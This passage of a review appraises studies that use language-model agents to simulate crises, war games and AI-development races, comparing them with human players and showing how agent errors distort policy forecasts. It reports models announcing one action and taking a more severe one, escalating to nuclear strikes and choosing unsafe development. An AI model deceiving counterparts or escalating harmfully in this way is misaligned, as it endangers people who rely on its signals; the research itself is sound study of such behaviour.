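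The advisers within each simulated team made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to its choices. GPT-4o's advisers were too agreeable with one another but, after long discussions, too aggressive towards the other country. A simulated cabinet like this lacks the dissent that might stop a real government from attacking.

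The other study with human players, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer models with groups of students at US universities in four exercises, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group represented a country or organisation and took one economic, one security and one political action per round, choosing from three to six options for each.

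In the first round, models chose the same action as the students in 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of decisions. In the second, they did so in 16% to 33%. Random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options, so the second-round results may be no better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models diverge from people as a crisis develops. But the comparison was unfair, because the students learned the results of the first round before choosing again, while the published prompt had the models choose for both rounds at once. The models matched the students best in the wildfire exercise, which had only one round. Usually only one group of students made each decision, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

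Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices were in the middle of the models' range. The study therefore shows no sign of a general bias towards peace or aggression. Avoiding escalation and preserving stability was the main theme in about a third of the models' explanations, yet Claude, Mistral and Qwen relied more on sanctions and supply-chain restrictions than the students did. A researcher who judged these agents by their explanations could think they were more peaceful than their actions showed.

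### Signals and nuclear threats

Payne's own experiment has no human players, but it gives the agents more room to bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and every nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made it more severe.

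| | Action matched the signal | Action was more severe | Action was milder | Games in which the model reached the level of a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 64% |

The models went further than they had announced in roughly 10% to 24% of turns. These figures include turns in which a model announced one hostile act and carried out a worse one, so cases of signalling peace and then attacking were less common. Claude exceeded its signal in only 3% of its low-level actions but in 70% of its mid-level ones, where nuclear threats begin.

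Payne calls much of this deception, but each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a false signal couldn't hide an attack in the same turn. It could only affect what the rival expected later. In one of Payne's main examples of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 had announced the same nuclear campaign it chose, and an accident turned that campaign into all-out war.

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games. Payne describes this as nuclear use, but a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike on the scale, so a game with only such a threat would also count. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it.

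No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was returning to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached the level of a nuclear strike every time and won six of eight games. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of deadline and story.

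### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, uses a much simpler game, which makes it easier to change one condition at a time. Agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. Each game could last up to ten periods, but in the basic version the agents didn't know this. The other versions added a third player, told agents the number of periods, or let them post public messages.

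Each of the four models played every version 20 times. The table shows how many games ended in war, with the rates for individual models calculated from the results that Chupilkin reports:

| | Basic version | Third player | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
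| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Most wars started in the first period, including 51 of 52 in the basic version and 60 of 80 even when the end was known.

Adding a third player makes war more likely partly because there is one more agent who might attack. If each agent had attacked as readily as in the basic version, and independently of the others, about 71% of three-player games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81%, which suggests that agents also became more willing to attack. That fits their private reasoning, which more often mentioned the danger of being attacked.

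The effect of messages is harder to explain. Chupilkin says agents used them to build trust, but agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version started in the first period. The content of the messages therefore can't have prevented attacks in that period. The agents must have been more peaceful because they knew they would be able to communicate, or because they had to write a message while deciding. A forecaster shouldn't use this result to estimate how much a hotline between two governments would help.

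When the game had a known last period, many agents reasoned backwards from it. They expected everyone to attack in that period, so they saw no point in holding back in the one before, and so on to the first. Chupilkin takes this as confirmation of standard theory, but the standard argument concerns games that continue after a defection. Here an attack ends the game, so the attacker gives up everything it could have earned later.

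Whether an early attack is worthwhile depends on numbers missing from the prompt. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points per period, added up over the game. Two players who keep the peace for nine periods and attack each other in the tenth get 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 points each. A player who attacks in period nine instead gets 8 × 3 + 4 = 28, and one who attacks in period one gets only 4. Peace until the last period is therefore a stable outcome, though it wouldn't be if the reward for a surprise attack were large enough. The agents that called immediate attack the only rational choice were applying a textbook result that may not hold in this game.

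Chupilkin ran the game without human players and doesn't claim that the results describe real states. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, people who knew the number of rounds often cooperated until near the end. Those games were different, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that every pair of people would go to war in Chupilkin's game, mostly in the first period.

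### Possible causes of escalation

The wording of the prompt matters. One of Payne's scenarios told agents that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. An agent that strikes first after reading this may just be following the story. Rivera and colleagues tried other changes, such as removing the nations' goals or telling the agents that the situation was only a simulation. None significantly changed any model's average escalation score, though GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions when it had no goals. Framing can therefore explain some of the extreme acts, but not all of the general drift towards escalation.

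The menu of actions can also make agents look warlike. Six of Payne's 30 options are at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. An agent choosing at random would pick at least one of them in 97% of games of average length (16 turns), more often than any of the models did. The high share of games that reached this level is weak evidence that the models are inclined toward nuclear war. But the menu can't explain why the models never made concessions, since a random agent would have conceded in about 27% of its moves.

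Lamparth and colleagues' measure has a similar problem. In the second move, it counted every option except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, even deterring an attack. Teams could choose any number of options, and the models chose more when they simulated a discussion, which may partly explain why they seemed more aggressive after discussion.

Another possible cause is the training text. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate. Payne points to Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable. War fiction and accounts of wargames could have the same effect, since a crisis that ends quietly makes a dull story. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base, the model closest to the raw text, fits this explanation, as does the textbook reasoning in Chupilkin's game. Nobody has tested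 it directly by changing a model's training text and then running the same crisis.

The scoring may be the simplest explanation for Payne's results. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An agent that showed restraint against an aggressive rival would usually lose, as GPT-5.2 did. People might well escalate under these rules too, so the most useful next step would be to have them play the same game. Rivera and colleagues' agents built up their forces even without a contest to win, so scoring can't be the only cause of escalation.

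### Forecasting an arms race

An arms race, whether between states or AI developers, combines settings in which models can make opposite errors. For example, in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where agents gave up nothing by helping, Claude Sonnet 4's private notes never mentioned withholding information from other agents, but in Payne's games it threatened to destroy cities 64% of the time. Even a small change to the setup can change a model's behaviour. In Chupilkin's study, Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version but always ended up at war once it knew the number of periods.

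Opposite errors can also hide each other by cancelling out. Suppose two rival states have a 30% chance of signing an arms-control treaty and, if they sign, an 80% chance of keeping to it in a crisis. The treaty then succeeds 24% of the time. In a simulation, agents that are too agreeable in talks and too aggressive in crises might sign 80% of the time and, after signing, comply 30% of the time, which also gives 24%.

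The forecast would be correct, but it would mislead anyone using it to decide what to do. If inspections could guarantee compliance, the simulated success rate would rise from 24% to 80%, while the real one would rise only to 30%, because the actual obstacle is getting the states to sign. To catch this error, a researcher has to check the negotiations and the crisis separately against human data.

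## Simulated AI races and AI regulation

People and recent language models have played the same game in only a few kinds of contest, including a simulated race between AI companies. The game leaves out nearly everything about real companies, but it allows a direct test of whether agents race more than people do, and the answer depends heavily on the model.

### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine. Whoever is ahead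 at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

Players also earn a few points every round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The cost of unsafe choices comes at the end. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, with a probability of

maximum risk × (unsafe choices / rounds played).

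The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. At a maximum of 60%, someone who wins a nine-round race after making three unsafe choices has a 0.6 × 3/9 = 20% chance of losing everything. The loser doesn't face this risk.

Whether racing is bad for the players depends on the maximum risk. If both choose safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. If both choose unsafe for nine rounds, each expects (18 + 50) × (1 − maximum risk), which is about 61 points at 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At the two higher levels, both players do better by choosing safe. At 10%, both do slightly better by racing, so the game isn't a social dilemma and an unsafe choice isn't really a defection.

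At every level of maximum risk, though, players have an incentive to get just ahead. Against a rival who always chooses safely, one unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize. It raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 109 when the maximum risk is 10%, and to 99 when it is 90%. If the rival responds with an unsafe choice, the lead disappears and both players carry the extra risk.

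### People raced at every level of risk

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 plus a bonus, and the prize was worth another £2. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter, but the gamble each person picked before the race didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development.

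Even the small drop from 10% to the higher levels is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The drop was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe, which is roughly the difference between a 45% and a 66% chance. The link was weaker in the preplanned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so some of the link may not be a reaction to the rival.

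The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both sides had just been safe, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

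### Seven models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play this game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development, first in rounds one to five with all risk levels combined, then at each risk level. In the last three columns, the models' figures cover whole races, while the human figures leave out the first round.

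| | Rounds 1 to 5 | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

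A forecaster who used GPT-5-nano would conclude that companies mostly hold back, while one who used a Gemini model would conclude that they mostly race. Their forecasts of the damage would also differ. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who was unsafe as often as the average player would lose everything 13% of the time among GPT-5-nano players, 51% among human players and 63% among Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite players.

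The choice of model would also determine which policies look effective. For example, a government might consider a liability rule that raises the maximum risk for a reckless winner from 10% to 90%. In the human data, this change reduces unsafe choices by 8 percentage points. They fall by 46 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 1 point with GPT-5.4-nano, but rise by 2 points with GPT-5-nano. With Claude Opus 5, the rule would seem to solve the problem, because the model chose unsafely in nearly every decision at 10% and in almost none at 90%.

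Opus 5's average of 33% would therefore mislead a researcher who counted every unsafe choice as a defection. The average implies that the model was almost always safe at 60% too, so two copies of Opus 5 did close to what is best for the pair at every level. They raced when racing benefited both of them and held back when it didn't. People did much worse, racing more than half the time even when it cost both players most of their expected earnings.

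GPT-5-nano's restraint is harder to interpret, because it cooperated least of all the models in Affonso's games yet was the safest of the seven in this race. Its caution also slightly lowers both copies' payoffs when the maximum risk is 10%. The label may explain this, since a model trained to be harmless may avoid an option called "unsafe" whatever its payoff. Pham and colleagues report a test with neutral labels only for a small Qwen model.

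### A human average without human reactions

GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average in the first five rounds, and its rates at each risk level were also close to the human rates. But Pham and colleagues found that it reacted to different things. For each group of players, they trained a program to predict a player's next choice from the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

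The 48% is a share of a small total, because the program predicted human choices only slightly better than chance. The comparison still matters for policy. If an inspection scheme persuades one of two companies to stop racing, a rival that reacts as the participants seemed to would also slow down. A simulation with GPT-5.4-nano would probably miss most of the rival's slowdown.

Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51%. But two copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the rival's last move may only reflect how the model acts in that version of the race. Pham and colleagues explain a similarly high figure for Opus 5 this way, and the same explanation could apply in part to Sonnet 5.

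GPT-5.4-nano's resemblance to people may also be limited to two-player races. In races with three to five copies of the model, it acted unsafely 84% to 87% of the time. The cause is unclear because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. No people have played these larger races.

The models' strategies were much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of every player's race by similarity and found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. The sample of 340 people was almost six times as large as each model's, which makes rare patterns easier to find among people, but a simpler comparison also supports the finding. When the researchers sorted the human players into four types, 39% were cautious starters and 50% were aggressive starters. GPT-5-nano was a cautious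 starter 99% of the time, and the three Gemini models hardly ever were.

Assigning personalities to simulated agents makes their choices more varied, but not in the way people's choices vary. Pham and colleagues gave simulated executives one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk, measured by a single choice between gambles, had almost no relation to choices in the race. That measure is crude, but a simulation that relied on such labels would still make company leaders' attitudes to risk look far more important than they were in the experiment.

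### Knowing the rules without following the game

Pham and colleagues also tested whether an agent could follow the race. They put questions about it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and collected 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
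| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

This model would have passed a check that covered only the rules. The game can run smoothly despite such mistakes, because the model doesn't keep the score. But an agent that can't work out the result of a move can't plan ahead, so its choices between safe and unsafe moves are poor evidence of how restrained or ambitious it is.

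The model's choices also changed with details unrelated to the rules. Pham and colleagues presented the same game in eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story changed the share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe.

The audit tested Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't one of the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models may understand the race much better. The audit therefore can't explain why Gemini raced and Claude often held back. Running it on those models would show which of their choices can be interpreted as strategic.

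### Regulators, developers and users

Races may also depend on whether anyone enforces safety rules. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had three agents play a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decided whether to trust AI, the developer whether to follow the safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. All three agents ran on GPT-4o in some games and on Mistral Large in others.

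If the user trusts AI, a developer that follows the rules earns 3.5 points. One that breaks them earns 4 under a lenient regulator and 2.5 under a strict one, so a developer earns more by following the rules only if the regulator enforces them. The regulator earns 4 points whenever the user adopts AI, and it loses 0.5 or 5 points for enforcing the rules, depending on the version. It has no reason to be strict unless it receives a large enough reward for catching offenders.

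In a second version, the user knows the regulator's reputation and trusts AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator now earns nothing. If the developer follows the rules, a strict regulator earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 points when the deduction for enforcement is small and 4 − 5 = −1 when it is large. Conditional trust should therefore produce strict regulation and safe AI only when the deduction is small.

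In one-shot games, neither model's agents responded to this difference. With conditional trust, GPT-4o's agents tended to trust, comply and enforce at both low and high enforcement costs, while Mistral's tended to do the opposite. Each model matched the theory at one cost and contradicted it at the other. A government that used these agents to decide whether to publish ratings of its regulators would reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it used.

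Buscemi and colleagues conclude that the agents were generally more pessimistic than game theory predicts, but this summary leaves out that GPT-4o was too optimistic when enforcement was expensive. The results also changed when the same three agents played ten rounds. GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents dipped and then recovered.

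The paper suggests that the models may have absorbed real public distrust of AI regulation from their training data, but it doesn't test this idea. The study also had no human players. The agents' behavior might help predict how AI advisers built on these two old models would act, but it provides little evidence about real users or regulators.

### High stakes and written-out payoffs

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-shot dilemmas about AI risks. GPT-5.1 wrote the dilemmas by turning risks from a public database into stories with the structure of a classic game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up.

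Each model played against a copy of itself. Across the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both copies cooperated 47% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 Nano, at 49%, was again far more cooperative than in Affonso's games.

The 47% counts pairs, while the 37% cooperation rate for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas counts individuals, so the two cannot be compared directly. If two people each cooperate 37% of the time and choose independently, both cooperate in only 14% of games. By that standard the average model is far too cooperative. But those people played abstract games for money, and people who read about an arms race might also cooperate more. No one has tested this by giving people the same stories.

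The stories account for much of the models' cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the share of outcomes with the highest joint payoff fell by about 11 percentage points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs if neither side backs down. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas, leaving only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time on average. A simulated AI race could therefore look cooperative or ruthless depending on whether the prompt describes a looming catastrophe or lists points.

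Cobben and colleagues also tested institutions that might help, such as binding contracts and a trusted mediator. The mediator worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But the researchers only added text to the prompt describing a mediator who privately recommends an action, and no negotiation took place. Part of the gain may therefore show only that chat models follow recommendations, which real governments often ignore.

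Other institutions backfired in Chicken. Neither side backed down in 6% of games without them, but in 26% when the prompt added messages between the players and 38% when it added contracts. Models often took advantage when told that the other side would back down, so an agent that readily follows a mediator may still exploit a partner's promise.

### How rules can build cooperation in

A proof-of-concept simulation from 2026 resembles a real AI race more closely than any of these games. Four agents play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each running on that company's model. Each turn represents a year, and test runs lasted three turns. In each turn, the agents can exchange messages and take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying their government or weakening a competitor. Agents sent more messages in the runs that judges scored as better for the world,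 but the simulation has no human benchmark, and several of its rules favour cooperation whatever the agents are like.

The simulated agents always report their actions truthfully, so none of them can secretly break an agreement. When real companies jointly promise to slow down, the risk that at least one cheats grows with the number of companies.

The simulated runs last only three years, which leaves little time for an agreement to collapse. An agreement with a 10% chance of collapsing each year has a 73% chance of surviving three years but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. The simulation's developers accept that such short runs can't support claims about long-term stability.

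An agent's total score combines its resources with an "alignment" score from a jury of language models. The developers found that a higher weight on alignment rewarded honest messages and restraint in buying computing power, while a higher weight on resources rewarded accumulation. Suppose a company that shows restraint loses 10 resource points and gains 20 alignment points. With equal weights, restraint raises its total by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If alignment counts for only 20%, restraint lowers the total by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. An agent that only maximizes its score would hold back in the first case and race in the second, so the researcher's choice of weights could determine the forecast before the simulation starts.

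Before an agent can carry out a plan, another jury checks it against the rules and the values assigned to the company. If the plan fails, the agent can revise it twice before losing its turn. The juries consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which also play three of the four companies. A company therefore needs its rivals' models to approve its strategy, unlike a real company.

The choice of model to play each company is a further problem. Anthropic trains Claude to behave as it wants an assistant to behave, which is weak evidence of how Anthropic's managers would act under competitive pressure. The agent playing DeepSeek repeatedly moved towards more transparency and democracy, contrary to the values in its instructions. The simulation's developers don't know why, but suspect that its structure may encourage such moves.

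A simulation's rules can also bias a forecast towards conflict, as in Payne's war games, where the more severe action gained territory. A simple check is to replace the language models with programs that only maximise their own score. If these programs also cooperate, the rules are enough to explain the cooperation, and the simulation provides little evidence about AI companies.

### A possible human comparison

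Intelligence Rising is a similar role-playing game with human players, in which teams represent governments and technology companies competing to develop very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that recurred in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 of them included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

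Players behaved far less harmoniously than the rules of the four-company simulation allow. Companies usually ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation was difficult and usually required a government to step in. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. Teams could act in secret, and stealing a rival's AI model or research was among the most common events.

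The two simulations share some patterns, such as companies siding with their own governments. But this agreement is weak evidence that the agents are realistic, because the four-company simulation ties each company's values to those of its home country.

Intelligence Rising isn't yet a strict human benchmark, because its findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and decided the outcomes of players' actions. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may influence how facilitators run it and what they remember. Many players were already worried about AI risk, and none had a real company at stake.

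The comparison would be much stronger if facilitators recorded how many agreements each game produced, how many of them teams broke and how often teams acted in secret. LLM agents could then play under the same rules, with the same freedom to lie, and researchers could compare the counts.

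## How errors in simulated cooperation carry into forecasts

Counts of agreements and broken promises would show how differently agents and people act, but not how wrong a forecast based on the agents will be. Whether a treaty holds depends on many choices at once, and the way they combine can turn a moderate error in the agents' behavior into a huge forecast error or almost cancel it.

### When several parties must comply

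Suppose five companies sign an agreement and each complies independently of the others. The table compares simulated companies that comply 70% of the time with real ones that comply 37% of the time. Both rates are illustrative, though 37% is also the average cooperation rate for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

| The agreement works if | Simulated companies | Real companies |
|---|---|---|
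| all five comply | 17% | 0.7% |
| at least three comply | 84% | 27% |
| at least one complies | 99.8% | 90% |

The first row compares 0.70⁵ in the simulation with an actual 0.37⁵. As in the treaty among ten governments, requiring everyone to comply magnifies the error, and the simulation overestimates the chance of success 24-fold. The same bias hardly matters when one complier is enough. The middle row may be the most dangerous in practice, because the simulation forecasts a probable success where failure is more likely.

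### When cooperation feeds on itself

Real parties also react to one another. A simple way to include this is

c(next) = a + b·c,

where c is the share of parties that cooperate now, a is the share that would cooperate next period even if nobody did now, and b measures how strongly cooperation now encourages cooperation later. If b is below 1, cooperation settles at a / (1 − b). With b = 0.8, it settles at 25% when a is 0.05 and at 50% when a is 0.10. An error of 5 percentage points in a has become an error of 25 points in the forecast.

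The error grows gradually. With the higher value of a, cooperation that starts at 25% reaches 30% after one period, 42% after five and 47% after ten. A researcher who compares agents with people over a single period would see only a fifth of the eventual error. An error in the response can have the same long-run effect, since leaving a at 0.05 and raising b to 0.9 also gives 50%.

Few data from humans suggest feedback as strong as 0.8. Conditional cooperators in public goods games give 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the others, so a group of only conditional cooperators would multiply an error by 2 to 3.3. Free riders would lower that multiplier. On the lattice network in Aragón, the students' reactions to their neighbours and to their own last moves imply feedback (b) of only about 0.16 near their average, which would turn a 5-point error into a 6-point one. A forecaster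 therefore has to measure the feedback in the relevant setting before assuming that a small bias will grow into a large one.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so their choices can't be treated as independent. If five agents each comply 70% of the time, the probability that all five comply is 17% when they choose independently but 70% when they always choose alike, and in the second case partial compliance never happens. A similar pattern occurred in the collective-risk games at 90% risk, where Claude and Gemini groups always succeeded and Qwen groups always failed. A forecaster using any one of these models would have been almost certain of the outcome, but human groups succeeded only half the time.

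Running the simulation more often doesn't solve this, because the extra runs repeat the same model's error. When any two of n answers have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Affonso's 25 models had an average cooperation rate of 39% and a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If a researcher in effect picks one of these models at random, ρ is about 0.20² / (0.39 × 0.61) = 0.17, and 1,000 choices by that model are worth about six independent ones. The usual margin of error would be 3 points, but the honest one is about 39. Even that assumes that the models scatter around the right answer. If they all share a bias, mixing them won't reveal it.

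Uniform agents can also make a policy's effect look easier to detect than it is. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that simulated answers vary too little, which distorts any measure that divides an effect by the spread of answers. On the lattice in Aragón, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17.0 points for students and 6.9 for agents. An incentive that raised cooperation by 5 points would equal 0.29 standard deviations among the students and 0.72 among the agents. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with independent participants needs about 185 people per group to detect the smaller effect reliably and about 30 to detect the larger. A researcher who planned the human experiment from the simulation would recruit far too few people.

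### Comparing two policies

A government may only need to know which of two policies works better. In that case a biased average can be harmless, as long as the bias is the same under both. Suppose it is considering inspections for the five companies:

| | Compliance without inspections | Compliance with inspections | Chance that all five comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real companies | 30% | 45% | rises from 0.2% to 1.8% |
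| Agents with an equal error | 55% | 70% | rises from 5.0% to 16.8% |
| Agents that ignore inspections | 60% | 60% | stays at 7.8% |

The agents in the second row comply 25 points too often, but inspections raise their individual compliance by 15 points, the same as in reality. The simulation still overstates the effect on the chance of full compliance, which inspections raise by 11.8 points in the simulation and 1.6 points in reality. If the programme were worth its cost only when it raised that chance by more than 5 points, the simulation would lead the government to fund it by mistake, even though it ranks the two policies correctly.

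The comparison in the last row can't be corrected, because the agents don't respond to what the policy changes. Several models in the collective-risk games, for example, contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. An average near the top or bottom of its range can also hide a response. The agents that Liang and Xu tested closed 98.9% of their deals, so even a perfect mediator could have raised their deal rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

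*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a general rule that the error in a comparison equals the difference between the errors in the two things compared. Ariq and Ahmad tested the rule on simulated robots, where a "policy" is a program that controls movement. Their learned model of the robots' world put about 98% of pairs of policies in the right order on one task and 90% on the other.

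Choosing a single best policy was riskier. On the second task, the loss from choosing the policy the model ranked highest rose by about three quarters when the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that looks good only because of an error. When Ariq and Ahmad then improved policies inside the learned model, the policies' real performance fell on average. Robot tasks are very different from treaties, but a ministry that searched thousands of treaty designs for the one its simulated agents rated highest would run the same risk.

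According to Hullman and colleagues, a comparison between treatments in simulated people is biased when the model's error varies with the treatment. High accuracy on individual answers doesn't rule out this bias. They cite Egami and colleagues (2024), who demonstrated a case where a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels had a bias of roughly 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

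*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether realistic answers lead to accurate estimates of treatment effects, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries read one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small models answered as each participant. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

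When Li and Ji showed the models how six similar participants had answered, errors in individual answers fell for all three models, but errors in the predicted effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The worst case was Claude 3 Haiku's prediction of how much people would do to get trees planted, where the error in the effect rose from 8 to 44 points. This outcome is the closest of the three to cooperation, because participants had to act for a common benefit instead of stating an opinion. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among people, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini. A simulation with that flaw would greatly overestimate how reliably people who favour a treaty act on it.

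Parties may also change their behaviour when they notice that a government has started acting differently, and patterns in past data then stop holding. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses it and cites an argument that small changes largely avoid the problem, because the public takes a long time to notice them. Language models learn from text about past policies, so a simulated response to a slightly higher fine is probably more reliable than one to an inspection system that no country has tried.

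### How well simulated people predict experiments

The best evidence of language models' forecasting skill comes from survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 take the role of many different participants, then predicted each effect by comparing its average answers between conditions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

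The journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. The correlation was lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but it was similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

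The predictions were much less accurate about the size of the effects. Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign that needed to raise support for a treaty by 5 points might therefore rely on a message that was predicted to raise it by 6 points but would actually raise it by 3.

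Other tests show the limits of this skill. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat more than 150 published experiments with simulated participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, it recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Forecasts of cooperation depend heavily on interactions, because a fine or a warning may work only if the other parties respond to it. Hullman and colleagues report that, depending on the model, simulated participants in the same project showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A government that screened ideas this way could conclude that many ineffective ones work.

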